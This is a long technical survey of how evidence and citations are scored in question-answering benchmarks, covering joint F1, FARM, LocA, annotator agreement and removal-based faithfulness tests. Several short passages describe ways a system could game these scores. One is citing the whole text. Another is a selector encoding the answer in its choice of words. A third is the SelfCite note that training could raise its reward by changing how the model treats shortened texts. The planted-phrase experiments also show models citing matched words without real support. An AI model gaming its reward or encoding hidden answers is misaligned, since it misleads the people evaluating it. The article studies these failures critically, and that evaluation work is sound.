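The evidence rule is strict about missing lines but doesn't penalize extra ones, so a model could pass by citing the whole text. The rule is also unreliable when a search tool selects the passages. With four retrieved passages per question, GPT-5's joint score was 34%, higher than the 28% it got with the full articles, although its answers were much worse (58% against 86%). The four passages contained all the gold facts for only 14% of the questions, so at least 20% of the questions passed even though the model never saw all the gold evidence. This probably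 happened because a fact the search tool missed had no line number, so the scoring program couldn't require the model to cite it.

Evidence that supports the answer can also be scored as wrong. In an early version of another test by Banerjee and colleagues, based on QASPER, about 44% of the citations pointed to a paper's title or abstract. An abstract often restates the answer, but QASPER's gold evidence excludes abstracts. After Banerjee and colleagues told the models to cite body paragraphs and marked the gaps between retrieved paragraphs, evidence F1 rose by 0.04 to 0.15.

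Asking for evidence can also change the answers. On the news questions, Sonnet 4.5 answered 68% correctly when it gave only an answer and 82% when it also had to cite lines. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 75% to 54%, perhaps because it struggled to answer and cite at the same time. A model's answer score from a test without citations may therefore not apply when it has to cite its evidence.

### Does a joint score measure what helps a reader?

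Schuff and colleagues object that joint F1 can be high even when the evidence is useless. In their example, a system answers correctly and cites two sentences. One is in the gold evidence and the other is irrelevant, but the system doesn't cite the gold sentence that contains the answer. The answer F1 is 1 and the evidence F1 and joint F1 are both 0.5, although a reader can't tell from the cited sentences whether the answer is right.

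Another objection to joint F1 is that it gives no credit for evidence that helps a reader spot a wrong answer. A system that answers 1988 and cites the sentence about the toll gets a joint score of 0, just as it would if it cited nothing. Yet the citation shows the reader where 1988 came from and why it is wrong.

Whether this second objection applies depends on the purpose of the score. If a developer wants to know how often a system gives a right answer with good evidence, every wrong answer should score 0. But if citations are meant to help people decide which answers to trust, a score that ignores the evidence for wrong answers leaves out the cases where a warning is most useful.

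Schuff and colleagues propose two other scores, neither of which requires gold evidence. The fact-removal score, FARM, measures how often the answer changes when a program removes sentences from the text and runs the model again. Let c_rel(k) be the share of answers that change after the program removes up to k sentences that the system cited, starting with those it rated most relevant. Let c_irr(k) be the share that change after it removes up to k sentences that the system did not cite. Then:

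FARM(k) = c_rel(k) / (1 + c_irr(k))

FARM is 1 if removing cited sentences changes every answer and removing other sentences changes none. For the 2019 model, removing up to four cited sentences changed 77.06% of the answers, and removing up to four other sentences changed 16.39%. FARM(4) is 0.7706 / (1 + 0.1639), or 0.662.

The answer-location score, LocA, checks whether the answer lies inside the cited evidence. If A is the number of answers, I the number inside the evidence and O the number outside it, then:

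LocA = (I / A) / (1 + O / A) = I / (A + O)

The 2019 model had 67.48% of its answers inside the evidence and 11.55% outside. Dividing the first share by one plus the second gives its score, 0.6748 / 1.1155, or 0.605. The rest of the answers were in neither group, for example because some HotpotQA answers come from article titles, which systems can't cite.

A system that cites the whole text could get a perfect LocA and a high FARM without helping the reader. Its evidence would contain every answer from the text, and c_irr would be 0 because there are no uncited sentences to remove.

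Copies also cause problems for FARM. If a system cites the sentence about the repairs and the program removes it, the system can still find 1976 in the later paragraph and give the same answer. LocA's scoring conflicts with the annotators' choice of evidence in this example. A system that takes "1976" from the later paragraph gets credit for citing "It reopened in 1976.", but not for citing the gold evidence, which doesn't contain the number. LocA also gives credit for citing any sentence the system took its answer from, even if that sentence doesn't support the answer.

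Schuff and colleagues also built two models that link the answer more closely to the evidence. One, called Select and Forget, first chooses the evidence, then masks every other sentence and predicts the answer from what remains. The other adds a penalty during training that depends on which of the four cases occurs. A right answer with the gold evidence gets no penalty. The best penalties they found for the other cases were 4.96 for a right answer with other evidence, 2.02 for a wrong answer with the gold evidence, and 3.10 for a wrong answer with other evidence.

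Joint F1 ranked these models in a different order from the new scores (all three models are now long outdated):

| Model | Answer F1 | Evidence F1 | Joint F1 | FARM(4) | LocA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 model | 63.8 | 79.3 | 52.5 | 66.2 | 60.5 |
| Select and Forget | 60.0 | 80.1 | 50.7 | 75.5 | 70.6 |
| 2019 model with penalty | 63.6 | 75.6 | 49.7 | 73.3 | 67.9 |

Even Select and Forget sometimes gave a right answer without citing any gold evidence. Only 1.8% of its citations contained no gold sentence, but 20.6% of the answers in those cases were exactly right, compared with 25.8% for the 2019 model. Select and Forget had access only to the sentences it had chosen, so either those sentences supported the answer or the answer was a guess.

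To find out which scores matter to people, Schuff and colleagues ran a study with 40 participants and 25 random HotpotQA questions. Each participant saw answers and evidence from only one source, either one of the three models in the table or the gold annotations, and judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers excluded 12.1% of responses because they took less than 15 seconds or more than five minutes, or because the participant already knew the answer.

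People judged the new models' answers more accurately than those of the 2019 model. The share of correct judgements was 10.79% higher for the model with the penalty and 9.17% higher for Select and Forget. People also accepted wrong answers less often, by 6.43% and 9.25% respectively. They overestimated the accuracy of the 2019 model by 2.93% and that of the model with the penalty by 0.87%, but underestimated that of Select and Forget by 6.40%.

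Joint F1 ranked the three models in the reverse order of how accurately people judged their answers. FARM(4) and LocA both ranked Select and Forget first, the model with the penalty second and the 2019 model third, which matches the order from fewest to most wrongly accepted answers. FARM(1), which removes only one sentence, matched the order for correct judgements overall, but FARM(4) and LocA did not.

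These rankings are weak evidence. The study had four conditions, but the comparison of rankings covers only the three models, because FARM requires rerunning a model and the gold annotations don't come from one. Three models can be ranked in only six orders, so a meaningless score would have a one in six chance of matching a human ranking perfectly and the same chance of reversing it. Schuff and colleagues compared 19 automatic scores with ten human measures, so many perfect matches and reversals should be expected by luck alone. The models also gave different answers to the 25 questions, and people have more chances to accept a wrong answer from a model that makes more mistakes.

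The objections to joint F1 follow from its formula, so they don't depend on the study. The study, which had about ten participants per condition, adds some evidence that linking the answer more closely to the evidence helps people judge it.

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) later compared more HotpotQA systems, with results less favourable to LocA. One system came fourth among the real models on joint F1 and third on people's ratings of usability, but last on LocA. Another system beat the other real models on every measure. The gold answers and evidence ranked first on the automatic scores but only eighth on usability, and people preferred the gold answers with all the sentences to the gold answers with only the relevant ones. Extra sentences lower evidence precision and therefore joint F1, so optimising for joint F1 would give a developer a reason to remove context that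 these readers wanted.

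## How does disagreement between annotators change the scores?

Two careful people can mark different evidence for the same question. Suppose a second annotator marks only "1974 and reopened two years later" for the question about the bridge, leaving out the first four tokens of the gold evidence. This annotator's token F1 against the gold evidence is 0.75. A system that scores 0.75 on this question therefore does as well as a human annotator, although the score looks mediocre. Evidence scores are hard to interpret without knowing how closely annotators agree and how the benchmark combines their choices.

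### Cohen's kappa and the text nobody marked

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of tokens on which two annotators made the same decision. In the first paragraph about the bridge, both annotators marked 6 tokens and neither marked 17, so they agree on 23 of 27, or 85%. Much of this would happen by chance, because most tokens aren't evidence. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

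Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each annotator had marked the same number of tokens but chosen them at random. One marked 10 of the 27 tokens and the other marked 6. By chance, both would mark a given token with probability 10/27 × 6/27, and neither would with probability 17/27 × 21/27. The sum is 0.57 and the observed agreement is 0.85, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or 0.65. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

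If the paragraph belongs to a text of 1,000 tokens and neither annotator marks anything else, they still disagree about the same four tokens, but raw agreement rises to 99.6% and kappa to 0.75.

Adding more unmarked text would hardly raise kappa any further. If both annotators marked B tokens and only one of them marked another D, kappa approaches 2B / (2B + D) as the unmarked text grows. That is the F1 between the two annotators, here 12/16. (To calculate F1 between two people, treat one as the system and the other as the gold evidence. Swapping them only swaps precision and recall, so the result is the same. With more than two people, average over all pairs.)

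Kappa and F1 are almost the same in a long document with little evidence, but they differ more when people mark a large share of a text. Two people who each mark half the words at random have an F1 of about 0.5 and a kappa of about 0. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, prefer kappa to F1 for this reason. Their argument is strong for one-sentence film reviews but would matter little for questions about whole research papers.

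### Statistics designed for spans

Kappa treats every token as a separate decision, whereas annotators choose whole spans. Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, offers several coefficients for people who divide a text or recording into units. They all have this form:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

One version of alpha ignores the gaps that neither annotator marked. For two overlapping spans, the observed disagreement is the number of tokens that only one of them covers, which is 4 in the bridge example. The expected disagreement is the average over all the positions in which the two spans could meet. For spans of lengths a and b, this average is (a² + b²) / (a + b). The bridge spans are 6 and 10 tokens long, so it is 136/16, or 8.5. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/8.5, or 0.53, however long the text is.

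Another of Krippendorff's coefficients counts the gaps too, by comparing which parts of the text each annotator considered relevant. It behaves much like kappa:

| Statistic for the two bridge annotators | 27-token paragraph | 1,000-token text |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens with the same decision | 0.85 | 0.996 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Alpha, counting the gaps | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| F1 between the annotators | 0.75 | 0.75 |
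| Alpha, ignoring the gaps | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The version that counts gaps adds up the lengths of the overlaps when it measures observed disagreement, so at that step it treats one ten-token span the same as two adjacent five-token spans. The version that ignores gaps keeps each span whole. It seems the better choice when annotators mark a few short passages in a long document and it matters where each passage starts and ends.

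A paper that reports "Krippendorff's alpha" for spans should state which version it used, because Krippendorff withdrew an earlier formula after a French research group found that it missed some differences.

Unlike alpha, gamma, a statistic from 2015, first matches one annotator's spans to the other's. It then compares the remaining differences with those expected by chance. If one person marks a long passage and another marks two short pieces of it, alpha counts both overlaps, while gamma pairs the long passage with one piece and treats the other piece as unmatched.

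None of these statistics measures whether a disagreement matters to a reader. Suppose one annotator marks the ten tokens about the repairs and another marks "It reopened in 1976." Both have given good evidence, but their F1 is 0 and the alpha that ignores gaps is −0.69, which is worse than chance.

### How closely people agree

DeYoung and colleagues report kappa over tokens for six of the seven datasets in ERASER, and describe the agreement as "substantial or better" throughout. The comparisons behind the figures differ:

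| Dataset | Kappa | F1 | Documents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 199 | Each of three hired annotators with their majority |
| Film reviews | 0.71 | 0.80 | 96 | Each of two hired annotators with their majority |
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.74 | 0.80 | 9,807 | Each of three original annotators with their majority |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 100 | The researchers with the existing evidence |
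| MultiRC (questions that need several sentences) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 99 | The researchers with the existing evidence |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 24 | The researchers with the existing evidence |

In the first three rows, each annotator is compared with a majority that includes their own marks, which raises the measured agreement. If three people each marked half the words at random, the kappa between any two of them would be about 0, but the kappa between each person and the majority would be about 0.5. If they each marked one word in ten at random, the kappa with the majority would be about 0.26.

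The film reviews show how much disagreement can matter. With only two annotators, a majority presumably means the words that both marked. The average recall of 0.989 fits this, because each annotator marked everything that both marked. The average precision of 0.693 would then be the share of one annotator's words that the other also marked, and the average F1 between the two could be no higher than about 0.69, although the table gives 0.80.

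BoolQ's articles average 3,583 tokens, and its kappa and F1 are almost identical, as the formula predicts for long texts with little evidence. FEVER has the highest agreement, but that figure comes from only 24 documents. Agreement also varied a lot within each dataset. For CoS-E, the standard deviation of kappa was 0.31, half the average.

DeYoung and colleagues didn't measure how well annotators agreed on the exhaustive evidence for clinical trials. They expected high agreement because the annotators were medical doctors. That is not a safe assumption, because two experts differed widely in the 2006 genomics evaluation.

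Annotators agree more when they have less to decide. In a check for *LITEX* (2025), a study of the reasons people give for their answers in e-SNLI, two annotators highlighted words in 201 items. They were given the correct label and a written explanation, and only had to find the words that supported the explanation. The IoU between their highlights was 0.89.

The two new annotators' highlights had an IoU of only 0.66 and 0.71 with the original e-SNLI highlights, even though the explanations came from the same dataset. One possible reason is that the new annotators shared an understanding of the task that the original crowd workers did not. Agreement within one team may therefore overstate how well a different team would reproduce the evidence. Benchmarks usually publish agreement from a single team.

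Agreement is much lower when the question is vague. Brandl and Eberle had three annotators read 520 Wikipedia snippets about 104 climate change claims and mark the words that supported or refuted each claim. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was only 0.36. One claim was that the polar bear population has been growing, with no place or starting date given. Two of the snippets gave specific periods, and one of those mentioned bears but not polar bears. An annotator has to guess whether such a snippet is about the claim.

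By contrast, two annotators in an earlier project reached an IoU of 0.73 on news articles about forced labour. They worked from 11 risk indicators that the International Labour Organization had defined. Those clear definitions probably helped, but the size of the gap in agreement is uncertain because the two figures use different statistics.

### Which reference does a system have to match?

When annotators disagree, a benchmark can keep all their references or merge them. Suppose three people mark evidence in a text with passages a, b, c and d. One marks only a, another marks a and b, and another marks a, b and c. There are three common ways to score a system:

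- **Best match:** calculate F1 against each reference and keep the highest.
- **Mean:** average the F1 over all references.
- **Majority:** calculate F1 against the passages that more than half of the annotators marked, here a and b.

| System cites | Best match | Mean | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| a, b | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| a, b, c | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| a, b, d | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

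Best match gives the first three systems the same score, while the mean and the majority rule both rank the system that cites only *a* lowest of the three. The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. The system in the last row, which cites a passage that nobody marked, scores lower than the first system on best match and the mean but higher on the majority rule.

The right scoring rule depends on why the annotators differ. If passage a is sufficient evidence, then b and c are optional context, and a system that cites only a should get full marks. If a reader also needs b, the annotator who marked only a made a mistake, and a system that repeats the mistake gets credit for it under best-match scoring.

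When a system is scored against the reference it matches best, adding a reference can raise its score but never lower it, so scores on questions with two references aren't comparable to scores on questions with four. In QASPER, 98% of the test questions have several references but only 74% of the validation questions do, so the same system would probably score slightly higher on the test set for this reason alone.

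A majority vote can produce evidence that no annotator chose. If three annotators each mark a different passage, no passage has a majority and the gold evidence is empty. Voting word by word can also leave only a fragment of each annotator's span.

### A test on legal problems

Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2024), in *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question*, compared two of these rules on real data. An Australian organisation had collected legal problems that members of the public described in their own words. About five lawyers read each description, chose the relevant areas of law, such as elder law, and highlighted the words that supported each choice.

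The researchers trained one model on the lawyers' majority spans and another on every lawyer's spans separately. They scored both models against the majority spans, and then against whichever single lawyer's spans matched best. (The models are based on BERT, a language model from 2018, so the scores are history.) Word F1 is the usual token F1, while exact-span F1 counts a span only if it has the same start and end as a gold span:

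| | Word F1, majority | Word F1, best match | Exact-span F1, majority | Exact-span F1, best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random spans | 27.2 | 42.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Trained on majority spans | 53.0 | 57.1 | 18.2 | 23.3 |
| Trained on every lawyer's spans | 52.8 | 57.3 | 11.8 | 19.9 |

Which model has the higher word F1 depends on the rule, but the two differ by only 0.2 points, less than the variation between training runs. On exact spans, the model trained on majority spans scores higher under both rules, although its lead falls from 6.4 points to 3.4.

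Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that both rules are acceptable, and that the majority rule is quicker because its gold evidence stays the same for every model. The comparison with random spans is another reason to be careful with best match. Switching to it raised the models' word F1 by about 4 points but the random baseline's by 15, so the models' lead over chance shrank from about 26 points to 15.

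This probably happened because the random baseline marks two thirds of all words, and best-match scoring compares it with the lawyer who highlighted the most. Its precision, which is roughly the share of all words that are in the gold evidence, was 17% against the majority spans and 31% against the best-matching ones. A system that cites too much will also benefit from this. Anyone who reports best-match scores should therefore report a random baseline scored the same way.

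Kurniawan and colleagues also estimated how well an expert could do against the majority spans, and got a word F1 of 94.2. For each description, they used the score of the highest-scoring lawyer, who had also voted on those spans. If only two lawyers annotated a description, each had half the votes. The researchers acknowledge that descriptions with few annotators dominate the estimate, and suggest excluding each lawyer's own votes before scoring that lawyer. Until someone does that, 94.2 is better read as an upper limit than as the performance of a typical lawyer.

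### What the human scores measure

QASPER, ExpMRC and HotpotQA all publish a human evidence score, but people and systems don't face the same test:

| Benchmark | References for a person | References for a system | Human evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QASPER | All but the person's own, usually two | Usually three on the same questions | 71.6 |
| ExpMRC | All but the person's own, one to three | Two to four | 90.5 to 97.7 |
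| HotpotQA | At least three new ones | One | 90.0 |

For QASPER, Dasigi and colleagues took the test questions with at least three references, scored each reference against the others, and averaged the results. They call the average, 71.6, a lower bound on human performance because a person has fewer references to match than a system does, and because experienced researchers would probably do better than the students and freelancers who did the marking.

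Leaving out an annotator's own reference can make human scores much lower than a system's. In the example with passages a, b and c, the annotator who marked a and b gets 0.80 on best match, while a system that cites the same passages gets 1.00. The average human score for the question is 0.76, so the system appears to beat people by 24 points. A fairer comparison would leave out the same reference when scoring the system.

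Cui and colleagues use nearly the same method for ExpMRC but describe the result as roughly a ceiling, because their annotators had seen the answers or hints about how to reach them. On the test set of Chinese exams, human scores were 97.7 for evidence and 94.3 for answers. Evidence could score higher because the answers came from three other people, who had to work them out.

The missing reference affects ExpMRC too. Each English question has two references, so a person has only one to match, while a system gets the higher of two scores if the scorer uses best match, as is usual. This effect and the previous one bias the published figure in opposite directions, and it is unclear which is larger.

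It would also be wrong to conclude from these figures that QASPER's annotators were careless, because they had a much harder task than ExpMRC's.

HotpotQA scores people more leniently than systems. Yang and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions and had at least three more crowd workers answer each one and mark the evidence. They then scored the original worker against whichever new reference matched best, but they score systems only against the original worker's evidence.

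Even with this advantage, the original worker chose exactly the same sentences as one of the new workers for only 61.5% of the questions, but gave exactly the same answer as one of them for 83.6%. Yang and colleagues suggest that choosing evidence is inherently more subjective than answering.

The reported "upper bound" for human evidence F1 is 97.6. It was calculated by scoring every worker against all the others and keeping the highest result for each question. Four workers form six pairs, so the figure describes only the pair that agreed best on each question. Hiring more workers would raise it even if nobody read more carefully, so a person or a system couldn't be expected to reach it.

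### When a system scores above people

On HotpotQA, the 2018 baseline chose evidence sentences as well as people did while understanding much less. When it received only the two relevant paragraphs, its evidence F1 was 90.4, compared with 90.0 for people. Its answer F1 on the same questions was only 74.7, compared with 91.4 for people.

The likely explanation is that the model had trained on about 90,000 questions with marked evidence, so it could learn the crowd workers' habits, such as whether they tend to include a sentence that only introduces a band. A new worker has to decide from the instructions alone.

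A system can also score higher than people by making the most typical choice. In the example with three annotators, the average F1 between pairs of them is 0.66. A system that always cites a and b gets a mean score of 0.82, because its choice lies between the shortest and the longest reference. Its evidence is no better than the annotators', since one of them marked exactly a and b.

A system that scores above the human figure predicts the annotators' choices better than another annotator would, provided that people and systems answered the same questions from the same information and were scored against the same number of references under the same rule. Such a system is useful to a developer who wants to produce more annotations of the same kind.

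It doesn't show that the system's evidence is better for a reader. To find out, someone would have to check which evidence is sufficient on the questions where the system and the annotators differ.

### Error or real variation?

One common view is that disagreement between annotators is mostly error. On this view, there is a correct set of evidence that some annotators miss, and better instructions or a majority vote will bring the data closer to it.

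QASPER partly supports this view, since about a quarter of the answers that Dasigi and colleagues checked were wrong. In the same check, only 77% of the questions had mostly correct answers, so a majority vote could easily fail on the rest. Best match works better because nearly every question had at least one correct answer, but it also accepts the wrong ones.

Better instructions increase agreement. QASPER's annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether the evidence was text or a figure or table, and Dasigi and colleagues suggest that this may be because their guidelines told annotators to prefer text. But under this rule, annotators all leave out the same good evidence, such as a table that supports the answer, and a system that cites the table may lose points.

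Another view is that much of the disagreement is real variation between competent people, so merging their choices loses information. Kurniawan and colleagues take this view of their lawyers, experts who often see a vaguely described problem differently. In *LITEX*, the explanations for 61% of 1,002 items used more than one kind of reasoning, although all the explanations for each item supported the same label.

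Even when annotators agree perfectly on the evidence, they may disagree about why it supports the answer. In one *LITEX* example, two people highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One reasoned that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether annotators differ in consistent ways. Four people had labelled pairs of sentences and explained each label. A classifier given one label and its explanation identified the annotator 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 96.4% when it was given the average of 50 labels and explanations from the same person, a stable pattern that random slips would not produce.

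The study is about written explanations, and people may be less distinctive when they mark spans. The classifier also recognised annotators partly by their writing style, such as the length of their explanations, which has no bearing on whether the explanations are right. The results are good evidence against treating all disagreement as random noise, but they don't show that every annotator's choice is valid. For example, someone who always stops at the first relevant sentence is consistent, but will regularly leave out evidence that a reader needs.

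When annotators disagree, a system's score depends on how their annotations are combined. Suppose three people mark evidence for the year a bridge reopened. One marks the sentence about the repairs, another marks "It reopened in 1976," and the third marks "A toll was charged until 1988." No sentence has a majority, so a majority vote would leave the question without gold evidence. Scoring the system against whichever annotator it matches best would give it full marks for citing the toll sentence, which doesn't support the answer.

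It would be better to check each reference for sufficiency, as Cui and colleagues did, and then apply best match to those that pass. The reference about the toll fails, while the other two remain as alternatives. This requires keeping each annotator's evidence separate, because after a benchmark merges the references, nobody can tell which passages were alternatives and which a reader needs together.

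## Does agreement with human evidence show what the model relied on?

A model can answer from its training data that the bridge reopened in 1976 and still cite the gold evidence. Its evidence F1 is then as high as that of a model that derived the year from the text.

DeYoung and colleagues call evidence plausible if people agree with it and faithful if the model relied on it. F1, IoU and AUPRC measure only plausibility, so ERASER also includes two tests of faithfulness that don't use the gold evidence.

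### Two removal tests

Both tests use the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer. Let p(full text) be that probability for the unaltered text. A program then deletes the cited evidence and runs the model again, and also runs it on the evidence alone:

deletion score = p(full text) − p(text without the evidence)

isolation score = p(full text) − p(evidence alone)

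DeYoung and colleagues call these scores "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency". The names are confusing because whether evidence is exhaustive or sufficient depends on the text and what a reader can derive from it, while these scores depend on how one particular model's output changes.

If the model relied on the evidence, the deletion score should be high and the isolation score low. Suppose two models read only the first paragraph about the bridge, answer 1976 and cite the gold evidence:

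| | Full text | Evidence deleted | Evidence alone | Deletion score | Isolation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that works out the year | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Model that remembers the year | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Both models have the same isolation score, but the second model's low deletion score suggests that it hardly needs the evidence, although a low score can also mean that the text states the fact twice. A negative deletion score means that the model became more confident without the evidence, which would be surprising if it had relied on that evidence for its answer. FARM, the fact-removal score, is similar but measures changed answers instead of lost confidence.

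For methods that give every word a weight, DeYoung and colleagues delete the highest-weighted 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. In 2020 they compared two such methods, attention and LIME, on the same models. Attention uses weights from inside the model, while LIME estimates how much each word matters by running the model on many altered versions of a text.

| Dataset | Agreement with people (AUPRC), attention | Agreement, LIME | Deletion score, attention | Deletion score, LIME |
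|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 0.187 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.036 | 0.213 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.028 |

Attention agreed with the human evidence better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, including these three, but LIME had the higher deletion score on all five. The difference on BoolQ means little because both deletion scores are close to zero. On MultiRC, though, deleting the words LIME chose lowered the model's confidence about six times as much as deleting the words with the most attention. The models are outdated, but the results show that the two kinds of score can rank methods in opposite orders.

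Another approach uses one part of a system to select the evidence and another to answer from that evidence alone. DeYoung and colleagues treat such systems as faithful by design. Brinner and Zarrieß object that the selecting part may first predict an answer and then select whatever text leads the other part to it, or even encode the answer in its selection. They instead train a classifier on the full text and train its word weights to explain the result.

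### Human evidence can fail the tests

If these tests measured evidence quality in general, evidence marked by people should score well on them. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) checked this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, using six datasets and four kinds of model. The simplest was logistic regression, a basic statistical method, and the most accurate was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

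With RoBERTa, deleting the human evidence lowered confidence by only about 0.3 to 0.5 on average, depending on the dataset. Keeping only the human evidence lowered it by 0.23 on e-SNLI and 0.15 on MultiRC. Human evidence also scored worse on the isolation test with RoBERTa than with the simpler models on five of the six datasets, although RoBERTa was the better classifier.

Sometimes the annotators were at fault because they marked too little evidence. One fact-checking claim gave the release year of the album *No Way Out*, but the annotators left the album's title out of the evidence. The model's confidence fell almost to zero when it was given only the text they had marked. In another case, a comment contained two personal attacks and the annotators marked only one. Deleting the marked attack had almost no effect on the model's output because the other was still there.

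In other cases the problem was the model. One pair of sentences describes a man who "sits" on a couch and a man "laying" on it. The annotators marked those two words, which do contradict each other, but the model failed to detect the contradiction from them alone.

A model's default prediction can also make empty evidence score well. When a comment contained no personal attack, annotators had nothing to mark as evidence. RoBERTa predicted "no attack" for an empty text, so in one example the empty evidence scored 0.971 out of 1 on the isolation test.

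Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring the model's confidence when it gets no text at all. Let N be p(full text) − p(no text), the amount of confidence that the text adds. Then:

corrected deletion score = deletion score / N

corrected isolation score = 1 − isolation score / N

Higher is better for both corrected scores, which Carton and colleagues limit to between 0 and 1. Suppose the model that remembers the year gives 1976 a probability of 0.70 when it sees only the question. N is then 0.20, the corrected deletion score is 0.10/0.20, or 0.5, and the corrected isolation score is 1 − 0.05/0.20, or 0.75. Both scores describe only the 0.20 that the text added, so they can look respectable even though most of this model's confidence came from memory. N is therefore worth reporting alongside them.

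Lower confidence doesn't always mean worse answers. On MultiRC, RoBERTa's accuracy rose when it was given only the human evidence, although its average confidence in its original answers fell. Removal scores also kept changing during training after accuracy had settled. A removal score therefore describes one model at one stage of training, and a low score for human evidence is not a good reason to think people chose the wrong passage.

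Newer models also rely on words that people would not choose. Brandl and Eberle had four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters classify texts and then pick the words that justified each correct label. Masking those words disrupted the predictions at least as much as masking the words people had marked, especially when no more than a tenth of the text was masked. Yet the models' choices agreed little with people's (kappa of 0.12 to 0.17) when the task was to find signs that employers had abused workers' vulnerability.

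The size of the effect depends partly on the masking order. Brandl and Eberle tested the words to find the most damaging ones and masked those first. The effect was weaker when they masked the models' chosen words in random order.

### Deleted words and inflated scores

Deleting the gold evidence from the bridge text leaves "The bridge opened in 1932 after nine years of work. It. A toll was charged until 1988." A model's confidence in its answer might drop because the information it used is gone, or because ungrammatical text like this was rare in its training data.

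*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) discusses the proposed remedy of retraining the model on texts with words missing, so that such texts are no longer unlike its training data. But retraining produces a different model, whose behaviour may not explain the original's answers.

Hsia and colleagues also showed that a developer can exploit the difference between normal and altered texts. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text was complete, had lost its evidence, or consisted only of evidence. Complete texts went to the original model. The program set the confidence in the original answer to 0 if the evidence was missing and to 1 if the text contained only evidence.

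The predictions and the evidence for complete texts stayed the same, but the deletion scores rose enormously:

| Dataset | How the evidence was chosen | Deletion score before | Deletion score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Film reviews | At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ | Integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 |

Integrated gradients is another method of weighting words. After the change, randomly chosen words scored higher than the words LIME had chosen for the unaltered system.

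With LIME on BoolQ, the trick reached the highest possible combined score, which is 1. The combined score is the deletion score minus the isolation score. If a model's confidence in the full text is c, the deletion score is at most c and the isolation score is at least c − 1, so the difference can't exceed 1.

Nobody would build this detector by accident, so the tests can still be useful to a developer examining an unmodified model. The result is a bigger problem for public rankings, where developers have a reason to raise the score, and for training a model on the score.

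*SelfCite* (2025) describes a training method of this kind, which deletes or isolates whole cited sentences and rewards the model according to the change in log probability. The two parts of the reward add up to:

reward = log p(evidence alone) − log p(text without the evidence)

The full-text term is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If training also changed the model that computes these probabilities, it could raise the reward by changing how that model treats shortened texts, without improving the choice of cited sentences. Computing the reward with a fixed copy of the model would prevent this.

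### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues added text that the model should not have cited, instead of deleting evidence. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained to answer with citations. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real user questions, using five retrieved Wikipedia passages.

The researchers took a cited phrase from each answer, usually two to four tokens long, appended it to a different passage, and asked the question again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated passage is not evidence about penguins, so a model that cites the passage for that phrase is probably just matching words.

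Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the new answers that repeated the original phrase, as 63% to 70% of new answers did.

The 57% is the share of cases in which Command R+ cited a passage that the researchers had altered to attract a citation. It does not measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. The model could also cite several passages for one phrase, so in some cases it may have kept the original citation and added another.

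In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and required it to give exactly one citation per sentence. They planted four words from the model's answer in a retrieved passage it had not cited. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

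The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of sentences on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on questions about web pages. The rate across all the Wikipedia sentences was about 13%, far below the 57% Wallat and colleagues reported. The model, the prompt and the one-citation rule all differed, so it is hard to say which caused the gap.

Khan and Bhuyan also ran the same altered contexts without the planted words as a control. The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. With the planted words, the new answer cited such a passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases. Without them, it did so in 100% of cases, because the researchers had selected passages that the answer cited. When they counted only citations for the planted sentence, the effect was 11% to 20%.

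They then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None moved its citations significantly less often than the original model, and one moved them 3 percentage points more often on the web questions. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, so it could have missed a small improvement.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation of their results. The prompt told the model to answer from the passages, and the altered passage contained words from the answer after the planting. A model that cited it may have been following that instruction clumsily.

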